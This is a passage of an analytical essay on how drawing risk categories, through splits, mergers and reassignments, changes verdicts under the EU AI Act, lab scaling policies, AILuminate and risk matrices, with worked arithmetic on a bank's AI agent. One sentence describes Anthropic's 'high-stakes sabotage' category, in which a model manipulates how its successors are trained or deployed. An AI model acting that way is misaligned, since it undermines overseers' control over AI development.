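# How the choice of action taxonomy decides outcomes in AI risk assessments

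## How categories enter an AI risk assessment

An AI risk assessment is a procedure for deciding how dangerous an AI system is and what its developer or user must do about it. The assessor starts with a taxonomy, a list of categories of actions, use cases or capabilities, and then applies a rule to the categories, such as banning everything in one, requiring tests for everything in another and leaving the rest alone. Two assessors who agree on every fact about a system and apply the same rule can still reach opposite verdicts if they draw the categories differently.

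Suppose an employer buys a hiring tool that reads CVs into a database, removes duplicate applications, scores each applicant and books interviews with the top scorers. The vendor can describe the same code as one system that ranks applicants or as four modules, one for each task.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. If the vendor's product is described as one system, those duties apply to all of it, including the scheduler. Describing it as four modules can take three of them out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude software that organises CVs into a searchable database and software that schedules interviews, and they list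 duplicate detection as an example of a narrow task that can also be excluded. The scoring module stays high-risk even by itself. The vendor may still gain nothing from the four-module description, because the Commission proposes to assess split architectures as a whole where the parts jointly influence a decision.

### The five steps

An assessor chooses a unit of analysis, sorts the units into categories, scores each category, combines the scores by a rule and assigns duties based on the result. Each step involves a choice of categories, which is easy to miss at some steps.

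The unit of assessment is what the assessor classifies, which may be a single action, a use case, a component, a whole system, a model or a company. Lawyers at Slaughter and May describe two extreme readings of the AI Act. Everything that connects to the internet could be part of one system, or every function inside every program could be a system of its own. The law must mean something in between, but they find little guidance on where. The appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* describes a recruitment platform that is a more complicated version of the hiring tool. A software vendor supplies the core, third parties supply specialised modules, and the employer adds its own language-model plug-in. The platform's overall purpose is probably high-risk, while some of its features, taken alone, might not be. The institute sensibly advises operators to write down where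 they draw the boundary and why, but the choice is still left to the operator.

Other frameworks use much smaller units. *AURA* (2025), a method for assessing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), scores one action at a time. Scored this way, the hiring tool might never fall under the category "ranks applicants", because the ranking could result from a long series of small actions, none of which ranks anybody.

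How a system is sorted depends on who describes it. Under the AI Act that is the provider, roughly the company that puts the system on the market. The system is sorted by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist for providers, makes identifying this purpose the second step, after checking whether the product is an AI system at all. The provider then looks for a match in the Act's lists, including Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. So the company that would bear the duties also writes most of the evidence for the sorting. But the Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning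 promote them.

Whoever draws up the taxonomy also has to decide whether categories may overlap. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating medical chatbots, uses six overlapping categories of risky language, so one statement can count in several. If categories are exclusive, someone has to pick the best fit for each statement, and the results for borderline cases depend on that choice.

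In the scoring step of the same evaluation, a language model rates severity from 0 (no potential for harm) to 5 (life-threatening if a patient acts on the advice unsupervised), using reference descriptions written for each category. Changing the categories requires rewriting those descriptions, which may change the scores.

Categories can also be hidden in the scale itself. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a common engineering method, for combining four kinds of effect in one severity scale from 1 to 10: annoyances, failures of secondary functions, failures of primary functions and failures of safety. Engineers then multiply the severity rank by other factors, although the ranks give only an order and multiplying them has no defined meaning. The final number does not show that four categories were merged before scoring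 began.

The AI Act has almost no scoring step for Annex III. If a use appears on the list, the system is high-risk unless the provider can invoke the Article 6(3) filter, which exempts systems that meet one of four conditions (such as performing only a narrow procedural task) and do not profile people. The European Commission states in its draft that there is no separate test of whether the system poses a significant risk, so meeting a condition is enough even if some risk remains. In a scored assessment, a bad category can still come to light later, when a supposedly minor item gets a high score. The provider's assessment under the Act has no later score, so a sorting error carries over into the duties that apply unless an authority reviews the classification.

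The combining step turns many scores into one result. *AURA* adds up weighted scores across contexts and kinds of risk, and separately measures how concentrated the total is, because a low average can hide one or two high scores. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) consolidates detailed risk levels into six broad dimensions of societal breakdown, including critical infrastructure failure and governance breakdown. These dimensions suit an assessor concerned with society-wide collapse, but a grave harm to a few dozen people has no obvious place among them. *Modelo de maturidade em gerenciamento de riscos em projetos* (2018), on how organisations manage project risk, includes the advice that anyone who combines small risks into an aggregate must take care not to lose the important ones.

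The last step is to assign duties, and this step varies most from field to field. The AI Act assigns them by tier. It bans some practices, places heavy requirements on high-risk systems and lighter transparency duties on others, and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. Its Annex III duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

AI laboratories have written their own rules based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a laboratory says it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February 2026 revision, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

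Drug law provides the longest record of how categories affect outcomes. Legislators sort substances into schedules, which carry different controls and penalties. The United States has had five schedules since the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. Since then, legislators have had to decide whether each chemical variant counts as an old drug or a new one, and prison terms can depend on the answer.

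### Five changes and four rules

Anyone who edits a taxonomy, or the sorting of cases into it, has five moves available.

- A split divides one category into several, with the underlying facts unchanged. In its 2026 revision Anthropic divided chemical and biological risks into "novel" and "non-novel" weapons.
- A merger combines several categories into one, again with the facts unchanged. Anthropic replaced two thresholds for AI that automates AI research with a single one.
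- Reassignment moves a case from one existing category to another. The hiring vendor relabels its scoring module as software for "organising CVs".
- Removal deletes a category. Radiological and nuclear risks are gone from Anthropic's list.
- Addition creates one. Anthropic now lists "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with wide access to sensitive assets manipulates how its successors are trained or deployed.

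Anthropic's change to its research thresholds can be described as merging two thresholds into one, or equally as removing the lower and keeping the higher. Williams and Freund note that the single threshold uses the wording by which Anthropic had already measured the higher of the old two. A reviewer learns more by asking what happens to a model that falls between the two old thresholds than by arguing over whether to call the change a merger.

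What an edit does to the verdict depends on the rule it meets. Four are common.

- A worst-case rule gives the whole the rating of its worst member or worst category. One life-threatening sentence in a chatbot's otherwise harmless answer makes the answer life-threatening.
- A tiered rule attaches fixed duties to each level of risk, so that crossing a line changes the duties all at once. An interview scheduler that starts ranking candidates takes on the full set of high-risk duties.
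- A per-category cap is a limit that each category must meet separately. A company allows its chatbot at most ten harmful answers a month in each category of harm.
- A pooled cap is a limit on the total across all categories. The company allows thirty harmful answers a month, of whatever kind.

Whether a change to the categories affects the outcome can depend on the rule used. If the company splits a category in two, for example, each half gets its own allowance under a per-category cap, but the pooled total does not change.

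Real frameworks also combine rules. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* uses a worst-case rule, in which the overall risk of a response is the highest severity in any category. It also counts how many categories are present, as a sign of harms that compound. A developer who split one of the six categories in two could raise that count without changing the response. The highest severity would stay the same, provided the judging model rated the two new categories as it had rated the original.

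### Why the lines are a matter of judgment

The facts only partly determine which categories a careful assessor should use. A scheduler does something different from a scorer, so a taxonomy that puts both in the same category is a poor one. But the facts do not determine how fine the categories should be.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a risk scenario into steps so that experts can estimate each one. Finer steps have benefits, but they can also reduce accuracy, and they raise the cost, which "can rapidly become prohibitive". The modellers therefore leave a step whole when choosing which sub-parts to include would introduce more error than asking experts for one overall estimate. They split the probability that an attempt succeeds quite finely, because it usually holds the most information. These choices are reasonable, but another team with different experts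 or a smaller budget could reasonably make others and get a different risk estimate.

The purpose of an assessment also affects how its categories are drawn. Annex III of the EU AI Act is exhaustive, so a use that is not on the list cannot be high-risk by that route, however alarming it is, until the Commission formally amends the list. The closed list makes the law more predictable for companies but covers fewer uses. An assessor inside a laboratory, whose main aim is to avoid missing new dangers, would probably want an open category for unforeseen ones, and would have to accept disputes over what belongs in it.

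### Honest, careless and deliberate changes

Since judgment is unavoidable, changing a category is not in itself a sign of bad faith. A change that alters a verdict can have three explanations, which call for different responses.

An honest revision of a risk rating is meant to describe the risk better. *Defining and Adopting an End User Computing Policy* (2019) documents a revision at a firm that rated the risk of spreadsheets and similar tools built by its own staff. The original colour rating ignored what would happen if a tool failed. While preparing for an executive meeting, the team noticed that a tool whose failure would be merely inconvenient could get the same red rating as one whose failure would cost money, so it changed the calculation to allow "inconvenient" tools only blue or green. The timing looks bad, because some red ratings disappeared just before the executives met. But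 the team published the old method, the new one and the reason for the change, so outsiders can check whether the reason justifies it. The reason is a good one for rating inconvenience below financial loss, but it does not explain why the new calculation also rules out red for tools whose failure would produce poor customer outcomes or damage the firm's reputation.

Assessors can also misclassify a system unintentionally, by misreading a definition, copying an old label or treating like cases differently. A draft by the European Commission contains a small example. It exempts CV-organising software as a "narrow procedural task" under point (d) of the filter, but such tasks fall under point (a), while point (d) covers preparatory tasks. The software is exempt under either point, so the error doesn't affect the outcome. Under a tiered rule, a similar error between two levels could change every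 duty the provider has.

Deliberate recategorization means changing categories or assignments to change the verdict rather than to describe the risk better. EU law treats it as a separate wrong. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to get around the high-risk requirements, it can impose penalties as well as order corrections. *Article 6*, as published by the European Commission, also requires providers to document their reasoning before the product goes on sale, which at least gives the authority a dated record to compare with the product.

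Motive is hard to prove from the categories alone, because all three kinds of change can produce the same text. Incentives are easier to see. Anthropic itself argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. That incentive is a reason to examine how a laboratory assigns categories more closely, but it is not evidence that anyone there did so dishonestly. The removal of radiological and nuclear risks is harder to interpret. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer think those risks are likely to end in catastrophe, which would make the removal an honest revision, but the new policy contains no explanation.

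## Calculating what a split or merger does under each rule

Whatever the motive for redrawing a category, anyone with the underlying figures can calculate the effect on the verdict. Take an invented AI agent that works for a bank. It reads customer records, drafts e-mails, issues refunds and makes transfers, and the bank expects these results in a typical year:

| Action | Number | Errors | Cost per error | Expected loss | Average loss per action |
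|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record reads | 100,000 | 1 | €500 | €500 | €0.005 |
| E-mail drafts | 20,000 | 20 | €50 | €1,000 | €0.05 |
| Refunds | 5,000 | 10 | €300 | €3,000 | €0.60 |
| Transfers | 500 | 1 | €9,000 | €9,000 | €18.00 |
| All | 125,500 | 32 | | €13,500 | €0.11 |

The expected loss is the number of errors multiplied by the cost of each. One version of the bank's taxonomy combines refunds and transfers into "payments", a category of 5,500 actions with an expected loss of €12,000. Another version lists them separately, but the agent behaves the same way under both.

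| Rule | Payments merged | Refunds and transfers split |
|---|---|---|
| At most €10,000 expected loss in each category | Fails: payments at €12,000 | Passes: refunds at €3,000, transfers at €9,000 |
| At most €5 average loss per action in each category | Passes: payments at €2.18 | Fails: transfers at €18 |
| Human review of every action in a category where one error can cost over €5,000 | 5,500 actions to review | 500 actions to review |
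| At most €15,000 expected loss in total | Passes at €13,500 | Passes at €13,500 |

After the split, the €10,000 cap applies to refunds and transfers separately, so together they may lose €20,000, even though the bank has made nothing safer. If the cap applies to the average loss instead, someone who wants the agent approved would keep the two together, because the 5,000 cheap refunds bring the average below that of the 500 expensive transfers alone.

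Under the review rule, the split saves the bank 5,000 reviews a year. This may well be an improvement, because even a perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of only €0.60 per refund, compared with €18 per transfer. But dropping these reviews is safe only if a refund cannot cost €9,000. If the agent can send a large sum to the wrong account and log it as a refund, the split removes review from some of the payments that most need it.

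Under a tiered rule, a split can move actions to a higher or lower tier, depending on which measure sets the tiers. If the bank's heaviest duties start at an expected loss of €10,000 per category, the split moves payments out of the top tier. If they start at an average loss of €5 per action, the same split moves transfers into it.

### What holds for any taxonomy

These effects have the same direction whatever the bank's numbers are, provided that each action belongs to exactly one category, no loss is negative and an edit leaves every other category alone. They also assume that people keep scoring the same facts in the same way, which they may not do in practice. For methods that sort actions into ranked classes, *a theoretical look at ordinal classification methods* (2021) gives a formal version of the condition on edits, called stability. After a split, every action from the old category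 must be in one of the two new ones, and no other action may move. An edit that breaks this condition also reassigns some actions, and the results below do not cover it.

Splitting or merging categories doesn't change a pooled total. The total is the sum of the category totals, and each action belongs to exactly one category, so its loss is counted once. This no longer holds if categories overlap, because some losses are then counted twice, or if someone removes a category along with its losses.

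The highest category average never falls when a category splits. Suppose a category of n actions has an average loss of a, and it splits into parts of n₁ and n₂ actions with averages a₁ and a₂. Then

a = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂) / n

The original category's average, a, is therefore a weighted average of a₁ and a₂, so at least one part must have an average of a or more. The other categories do not change, so a split never lowers the highest average. By the same reasoning, a merger never raises it. Merging every category into one gives the overall average, €0.11 for the bank's agent, and no taxonomy can bring the highest average below that.

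*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) applies the same identity to insurers' customer classes. Merging two classes can reduce the differences between classes in, say, the proportion of women or of an ethnic group, but it can also move premiums away from each customer's actual risk. So a merger that dilutes a high average can have a good purpose, although low-risk customers then pay part of the cost of high-risk ones.

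Splitting categories finely enough will always satisfy a per-category cap on totals, unless a single indivisible item exceeds the cap. If every item has its own category, each category's total is that item's loss, so every category meets the cap as long as no item exceeds it. If an item does exceed the cap, any category that contains it will too, because the other losses in the category cannot be negative.

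Keeping every category under the cap doesn't take many categories. If you start with the finest list and merge any two categories whose combined loss fits under the cap, until no such pair is left, the remaining categories average more than half the cap each. Their number is therefore less than twice the total loss divided by the cap. For the bank that is 2 × 13,500 / 10,000, or 2.7, so two categories are enough. The bank could put record reads and transfers under "account operations", at €9,500, and e-mail drafts and refunds under "customer service", at €4,000.

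That list is shorter than the three-category list that failed, so a reviewer who looks only for suspiciously fine divisions would miss the regrouping. The list also meets the €5 cap on averages, at about €0.09 and €0.16 per action. Imposing both caps therefore stops the original split and the original merger but not this regrouping. A pooled cap of €10,000 would stop all three.

The smallest loss that a split can't divide further depends on whether the cap applies to forecasts or to recorded losses. In the forecast, each transfer carries an expected loss of €18. If an error is equally likely to fall among domestic or foreign transfers, the bank could split them into two categories with a forecast loss of €4,500 each, which would satisfy even a €5,000 cap. A cap on recorded losses is harder to get around, because the one transfer that goes wrong adds its full €9,000 to whichever category it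 is in.

Under a worst-case rule, a split never changes the rating of the agent as a whole, because the agent's worst error costs €9,000 however its actions are categorised. But a split can reduce the number of actions that need review. Each action's new category contains only actions that were already grouped with it, so an action that needed no review before will still need none, and some that did need review may no longer need it. A merger can add reviews but never remove them. If the bank had a single category, its staff would have to check all 125,500 actions.

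### Rating frequency and severity separately

Many assessors rate how often an error happens and how severe it is, then look up a priority in a grid called a risk matrix, rather than calculating expected losses. A split has a less predictable effect under this method, because each part has fewer errors than the whole but its typical error may be more or less severe.

Suppose the bank calls errors frequent if there are more than five a year and serious if they cost more than €250 each. Errors that are both get a high rating, errors that are only one get a medium rating, and the rest get a low one. Merged payments, with 11 errors averaging about €1,091, rate high. After the split, refunds still rate high but transfers drop to medium, although transfers cause three times the loss. Transfers now have the same rating as record reads, which cost the bank €500 a year. The bank could stop refunds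 from ranking above transfers by raising the threshold for serious errors to €1,000, but refunds would then also drop to medium, and splitting payments would leave neither part with a high rating.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed such faults mathematically. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and it can give identical ratings to risks of very different size. Cox found that decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones when frequent errors tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as they are at the bank. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards, one of them a fuel leak, in the wrong order.

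Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), the national edition of the international standard IEC 31010, notes that identifying risks in more detail produces more scenarios, each with a lower likelihood. It advises assessors to decide how to group scenarios before ranking any. The previous edition, Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011), also stated that the finer analysis "will underestimate the actual level of risk". The 2021 edition omits that warning, although the arithmetic has not changed.

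The newer edition also recommends scales on which each step is about ten times the one before. On such a scale, the bank could split its transfers among ten destination countries and turn a risk of one €9,000 error a year into ten risks of one such error a decade, each one step lower in likelihood. The matrix has no way to add the ten risks back together. Both editions list this as a limitation of the method, since an assessor cannot say how many low risks equal a medium one.

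### Ignoring small probabilities

Some rules exclude a risk if its probability is low enough. This is the *de minimis* principle, and one commonly suggested cut-off is one in a million.

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that no single cut-off suits every case. A fatality risk of one in a trillion sounds negligible, but in an imaginary population of 10²⁰ people it would kill about a hundred million. The cut-off therefore has to depend on context, including how many people bear the risk, so the verdict depends on how the assessor groups those people. For example, each town considering a new chemical might find the risk to its own residents negligible. If enough towns allow it on that basis, somebody will almost certainly die, so the same risk is not negligible for the country as a whole.

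On their view, a defender of the principle has no satisfactory way to apply it. Applying it town by town can mean treating a nearly certain death as too trivial to consider. Applying it to the whole population requires considering everyone over the long run, along with any other chemicals that later decisions will introduce, which no regulator can do. If decision makers may choose the level themselves, the principle has contradictory implications.

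The same problem arises with the bank's transfers, each of which has a 0.2% chance of a €9,000 error. If the bank ignores any probability below 1%, it can ignore every transfer in turn, although the chance of at least one error in 500 independent transfers is 63%. Like the per-category cap, this threshold applies to each part separately, so an assessor can divide a probability, like a loss, until every part is below the threshold.

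Lundgren and Stefánsson have a second objection that does not depend on division. If two playground paints are alike except that one carries a minute risk of cancer for children with a rare condition, a rule that ignores the risk rates them as equal, even though the paint without the risk is plainly better. The objection is convincing, but it applies only to rules that disregard small risks entirely. A rule that gives them less weight could still rank the safer paint higher.

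The main defence of the principle is practical: assessors have limited time and information, and a threshold might save them effort. Aven and Seif call the principle a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) quotes and answers this defence. Stefánsson and Lundgren had argued earlier that better knowledge of the probabilities would not remove the difficulty, because the problem of division comes back at every level of certainty that has a threshold. The practical defence still has some force, since anyone assessing the bank's agent has to leave something out. It is much weaker if the assessor can also choose the units, or never checks what the ignored items add up to.

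Another reply changes what the threshold measures. The philosopher Martin Smith judges whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the bad outcome would be, whatever its probability. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) give three arguments against this version. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to them and outlines ways to modify the theory.

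Smith's idea is attractive to someone drawing up a taxonomy because dividing the transfers would presumably not make a mistyped account number negligible. It is an ordinary slip whether the bank looks at one transfer or at five hundred. But somebody has to judge what is abnormal, and a bank with an interest in the answer could argue about that just as it could argue about a category line.

### What splitting does to test results

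So far we have assumed that the bank knows its error rates. In practice, it has to estimate them from tests, and it needs separate evidence for each category.

Suppose the bank tests every category separately, each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and one alarm is enough to suspend the agent. With four independent categories, a harmless agent passes all the tests with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the bank suspends it wrongly 19% of the time. With eight independent categories, the figure is 34%. In practice, false alarms in different categories often share a cause, such as a flaw in how the tests simulate customers, so they tend to occur together. This usually brings the combined rate down towards 5%.

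The bank can restore the overall rate by dividing it equally among the categories, which allows 1.25% each for four categories. But a test that raises fewer false alarms also misses more real problems. *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021) deals with a similar trade-off in estimating averages. Merging categories tightens the estimates by giving each category a larger share of the permitted error, but it also loosens them because a merged category has to take the worst value of anything in it.

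The paper's method therefore looks for categories with similar values to merge. In one example with exponentially rising values, it combines the 70 lowest categories into one and leaves the 15 highest separate. By the same logic, the bank should consider merging record reads with e-mail drafts long before it merges anything with transfers.

Splitting also weakens the evidence from tests in which nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after n clean trials. For 300 clean trials it is about 1%. If the bank divides the same trials into six groups of 50, the bound for each group is about 6%, or about 9% if the bank wants 95% confidence in all six bounds at once. The trials that showed a failure rate below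 2% before the split are therefore too few to show it for any single group. Lowering each group's bound to 1% would take 1,800 trials in total.

The pooled figure of 1% describes only the mix of actions that the bank tested, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If the bank draws 300 actions in proportion to the agent's real work, it will test about one transfer, although transfers cause two-thirds of the expected loss. Even 50 clean trials of transfers would only just rule out a failure rate of 6%, which would mean 30 errors and a loss of €270,000 a year. To show with 95% confidence that losses from transfers will stay under the €10,000 cap, the bank would need about 1,350 clean trials, more transfers than the agent makes in two and a half years.

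Whether small categories help a developer depends on who bears the burden of proof. A developer who must demonstrate safety in each category will want few categories, so that each contains more trials. If a regulator must demonstrate danger instead, the developer may prefer many small categories, because a few failures in a small category are weak evidence of danger.

### How AILuminate combines its grades

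MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, has used two different rules for combining categories in successive versions of its safety test, now called AILuminate. The test sends a chatbot prompts, grouped by hazard, that are designed to elicit dangerous or illegal answers, and measures the percentage of unsafe responses.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes the trial version, which covered seven hazards and used a worst-case rule. A chatbot's overall grade was its lowest hazard grade, a rule the developers chose to avoid overstating safety. Five of the 13 chatbots they tested were high risk overall, but two of those five were high risk for only some hazards.

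Version 1.0 pools the responses instead. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, base the overall grade on the percentage of unsafe responses across all 12 hazards, and they report a separate grade for each hazard. Both kinds of grade compare the chatbot with a reference score, taken from the two best-scoring small open models:

| Grade | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference score |
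| Very Good | At most half the reference score |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference score |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference score |
| Poor | 3 times the reference score or more |

MLCommons still publishes essentially the same scale.

The change of rule matters most for a chatbot that does badly on one hazard. Suppose each of the twelve hazards has 1,000 prompts and a reference score of 1%, and a chatbot gives unsafe responses to 6% of the prompts on "indiscriminate weapons" and 0.5% of those on each of the other eleven. In total, 115 of its 12,000 responses are unsafe, or 0.96%, so its overall grade is Good even though its weapons grade is Poor. Under the trial version's rule, the weapons grade would have decided the overall result.

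Splitting a category can change the new overall grade, even though the grade is based on a pooled total, because MLCommons allots prompts by category. Each hazard counts for one-twelfth of the grade, regardless of how grave it is or how often real users ask about it. The weapons category covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. If MLCommons made these five separate hazards with 1,000 prompts each, and the chatbot failed on 6% of each set, it would give 355 unsafe responses out of 16,000, or 2.2%, and its overall grade would fall to Fair. If MLCommons instead sorted the existing 1,000 weapons prompts into five groups of 200, the overall grade would stay at Good because the pooled total would not change.

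Equal allotment was probably still a sensible choice once MLCommons had decided to pool. The trial version had between 1,810 and 27,250 prompts per hazard, and 63% of all prompts were about hate, so a pooled grade would have made it mainly a test of hate speech.

Moving unsafe responses from one hazard to another can also change the hazard grades, because each hazard has its own reference score. In the trial version, these scores ranged from 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons to 3.0% for sex-related crimes. A chatbot with 1% unsafe responses in both categories would have had more than three times the reference score in the first and a third of it in the second. Version 1.0 files each unsafe response under the hazard of the prompt, even if a prompt about defamation leads the chatbot to help with a crime. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It can distort the hazard grades, but the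 overall grade counts each unsafe response once, whatever its category.

Each hazard grade is based on fewer prompts than the overall grade. A chatbot with no unsafe responses to the 1,000 prompts on one hazard earns Excellent, although its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, three times the limit for that grade. That figure falls to 0.025% if none of 12,000 responses is unsafe. Neither figure accounts for mistakes by the software that judges the responses. Ghosh and colleagues consider these mistakes the largest source of error and warn that the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade.

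What a benchmark pools also affects its published results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate under standard use, and that every model tested did worse when prompts were designed to defeat its safeguards. MLCommons measures resistance to such attacks in a separate benchmark, so a poor result there does not lower a model's ordinary safety grade.

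## Classifying a system under Annex III of the EU AI Act

AILuminate grades a chatbot by counting its unsafe answers, whereas a provider classifies a system under Annex III of the EU AI Act by answering a series of questions about it. The answers determine whether the provider has to meet all the high-risk requirements or almost none of them. The provider first establishes whether the system is an AI system, what its intended purpose is, and whether Annex III lists that use. If Annex III lists it, the provider checks whether the system meets one of the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3), and whether it profiles people, which rules out the exemption. A provider that can still claim the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

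Most of the detail comes from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Companies had until 23 July to suggest changes, according to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the wording may still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably start from them when they check a provider's classification.

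### What the provider says the system is for

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only follows rules written by people is outside the definition. The hiring vendor's duplicate detector might therefore fall outside the Act if it is a separate program that checks whether two applications give the same e-mail address. A detector that has learned to recognise the same CV in two different layouts would still meet the definition.

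The provider must then state the intended purpose before the product goes on sale, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. A use that the provider did not intend but could have predicted counts as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is outside the intended purpose by definition.

General-purpose assistants are difficult to classify because their provider may not have any particular use in mind. In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission proposes that if the provider presents an assistant as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of its intended purpose by default. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If the terms of service forbid using an assistant for hiring, but a video on the provider's website shows a recruiter asking it for the five best CVs,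 the video outweighs the terms. If the provider takes the video down and repeats the exclusion in its manual and sales material, the assistant can fall outside the hiring category without any change to its code.

BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a September paper from a software trade group, objects that this default replaces a test of purpose with a test of capability. BSA argues that no provider can technically prevent every high-risk use of a general assistant. But the Commission's draft bases classification on how providers describe their products, and clearly excluding a use in all the materials seems to be enough to avoid classification for that use, even if a customer could ignore the exclusion. BSA's objection is stronger for a provider that says nothing about hiring, because under paragraph 12 a system with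 no specified use could be treated as intended for hiring, credit scoring and all the other high-risk uses.

### Matching the use to the list

Annex III has eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

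Only certain uses within each area are high-risk. The European Commission gives examples of very similar products that fall on different sides of the line:

| On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who runs the tool |
| Shows a job advertisement to people selected by age or education | Places the advertisement on a website because of the site's content |
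| Compares a traveller's face with the passport photo and a criminal database | Compares the face with the passport photo only |
| Scores a consumer's creditworthiness | Scores a company's creditworthiness from its accounts |

The two products in the first row could use the same algorithm to match CVs with vacancies. The Commission leaves the jobseeker's tool off the Annex III list because the jobseeker controls it and no employer sees the results. A similar system is on the list if an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies to its clients. The distinction makes sense because a jobseeker can ignore a bad suggestion from an app more easily than a caseworker's decision about which vacancies to offer.

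The line between people and companies in the last row is harder to defend. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons even when they act in a professional capacity. Yet its first example exempts a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business, as long as the system uses only business data. A lender could refuse the owner the same loan over a low score based on either kind of data. A vendor could therefore take a credit-scoring tool out of Annex III by removing the owner's personal finances from its inputs, although many sole traders' personal and business accounts barely differ.

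Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from Annex III. In paragraphs 70 and 71, the Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose, and that human oversight is already required of high-risk systems. One of its examples is a tool that runs background checks on job applicants and labels them low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews the results, but recruiters with many applications may drop the "high risk" ones before the reviewer opens the files. The amount of human involvement matters only at the next step, where it can help show that the system's own task is minor.

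### How the exemption entered the Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal treated every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk and had no further step for exempting any of them. Companies objected that the list alone would catch harmless tools, and the Commission's current examples support that objection. For example, software that thanks applicants for applying, using the right name and pronouns, falls within the listed recruitment use. Without an exemption, its maker would have to meet the same requirements as the maker of a tool that ranks applicants.

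Both of the EU's legislative bodies wanted fewer of the listed systems to count as high-risk. In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed to exempt systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision. In 2023 the Parliament proposed that a listed system should be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify an authority, which could have objected within three months. The final law instead sets four fixed conditions for exemption, which the provider can apply without waiting for approval.

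During the negotiations in October 2023, the Parliament's legal service warned that a draft of these conditions gave developers too much room for interpretation and made the law uncertain. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued in 2024 that lobbying had weakened the whole Act, leaving it with far-reaching exceptions and too much reliance on companies to certify themselves.

The companies were right that the list needed an exemption, but that doesn't justify letting providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. The exemption splits every listed use into two categories with very different duties, and providers, who have the most to gain from the lighter duties, choose the category. The Parliament's notification procedure would have kept an exemption but let an authority object before a product went on sale. It would also have delayed products and required enough officials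 to read the notifications.

### The four conditions

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to be exempt, but under paragraph 88 of the Commission's draft, all four should be interpreted narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They must also fit the general principle that an exempt system does not materially influence the decision. An authority still could not reject an exemption just because some risk remains, but it could argue that a task with real influence on the outcome is not "narrow" or "preparatory".

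The first condition for exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, such as converting files or sorting them into fixed categories. A system that sorts school applications by the grade level applied for meets it, because the applicants have already stated the level and the system does not assess their suitability. In paragraph 93, the Commission excludes systems that rank or score their input data, or label it "useful" or "less useful" for the person who decides. A system that put the most useful applications at the top would therefore probably lose the exemption, even if school staff still read every application.

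The Commission applies the same distinction to visa files. Software may sort documents into folders such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", but it may not label a document as less useful, hide it or suggest what the official should do next.

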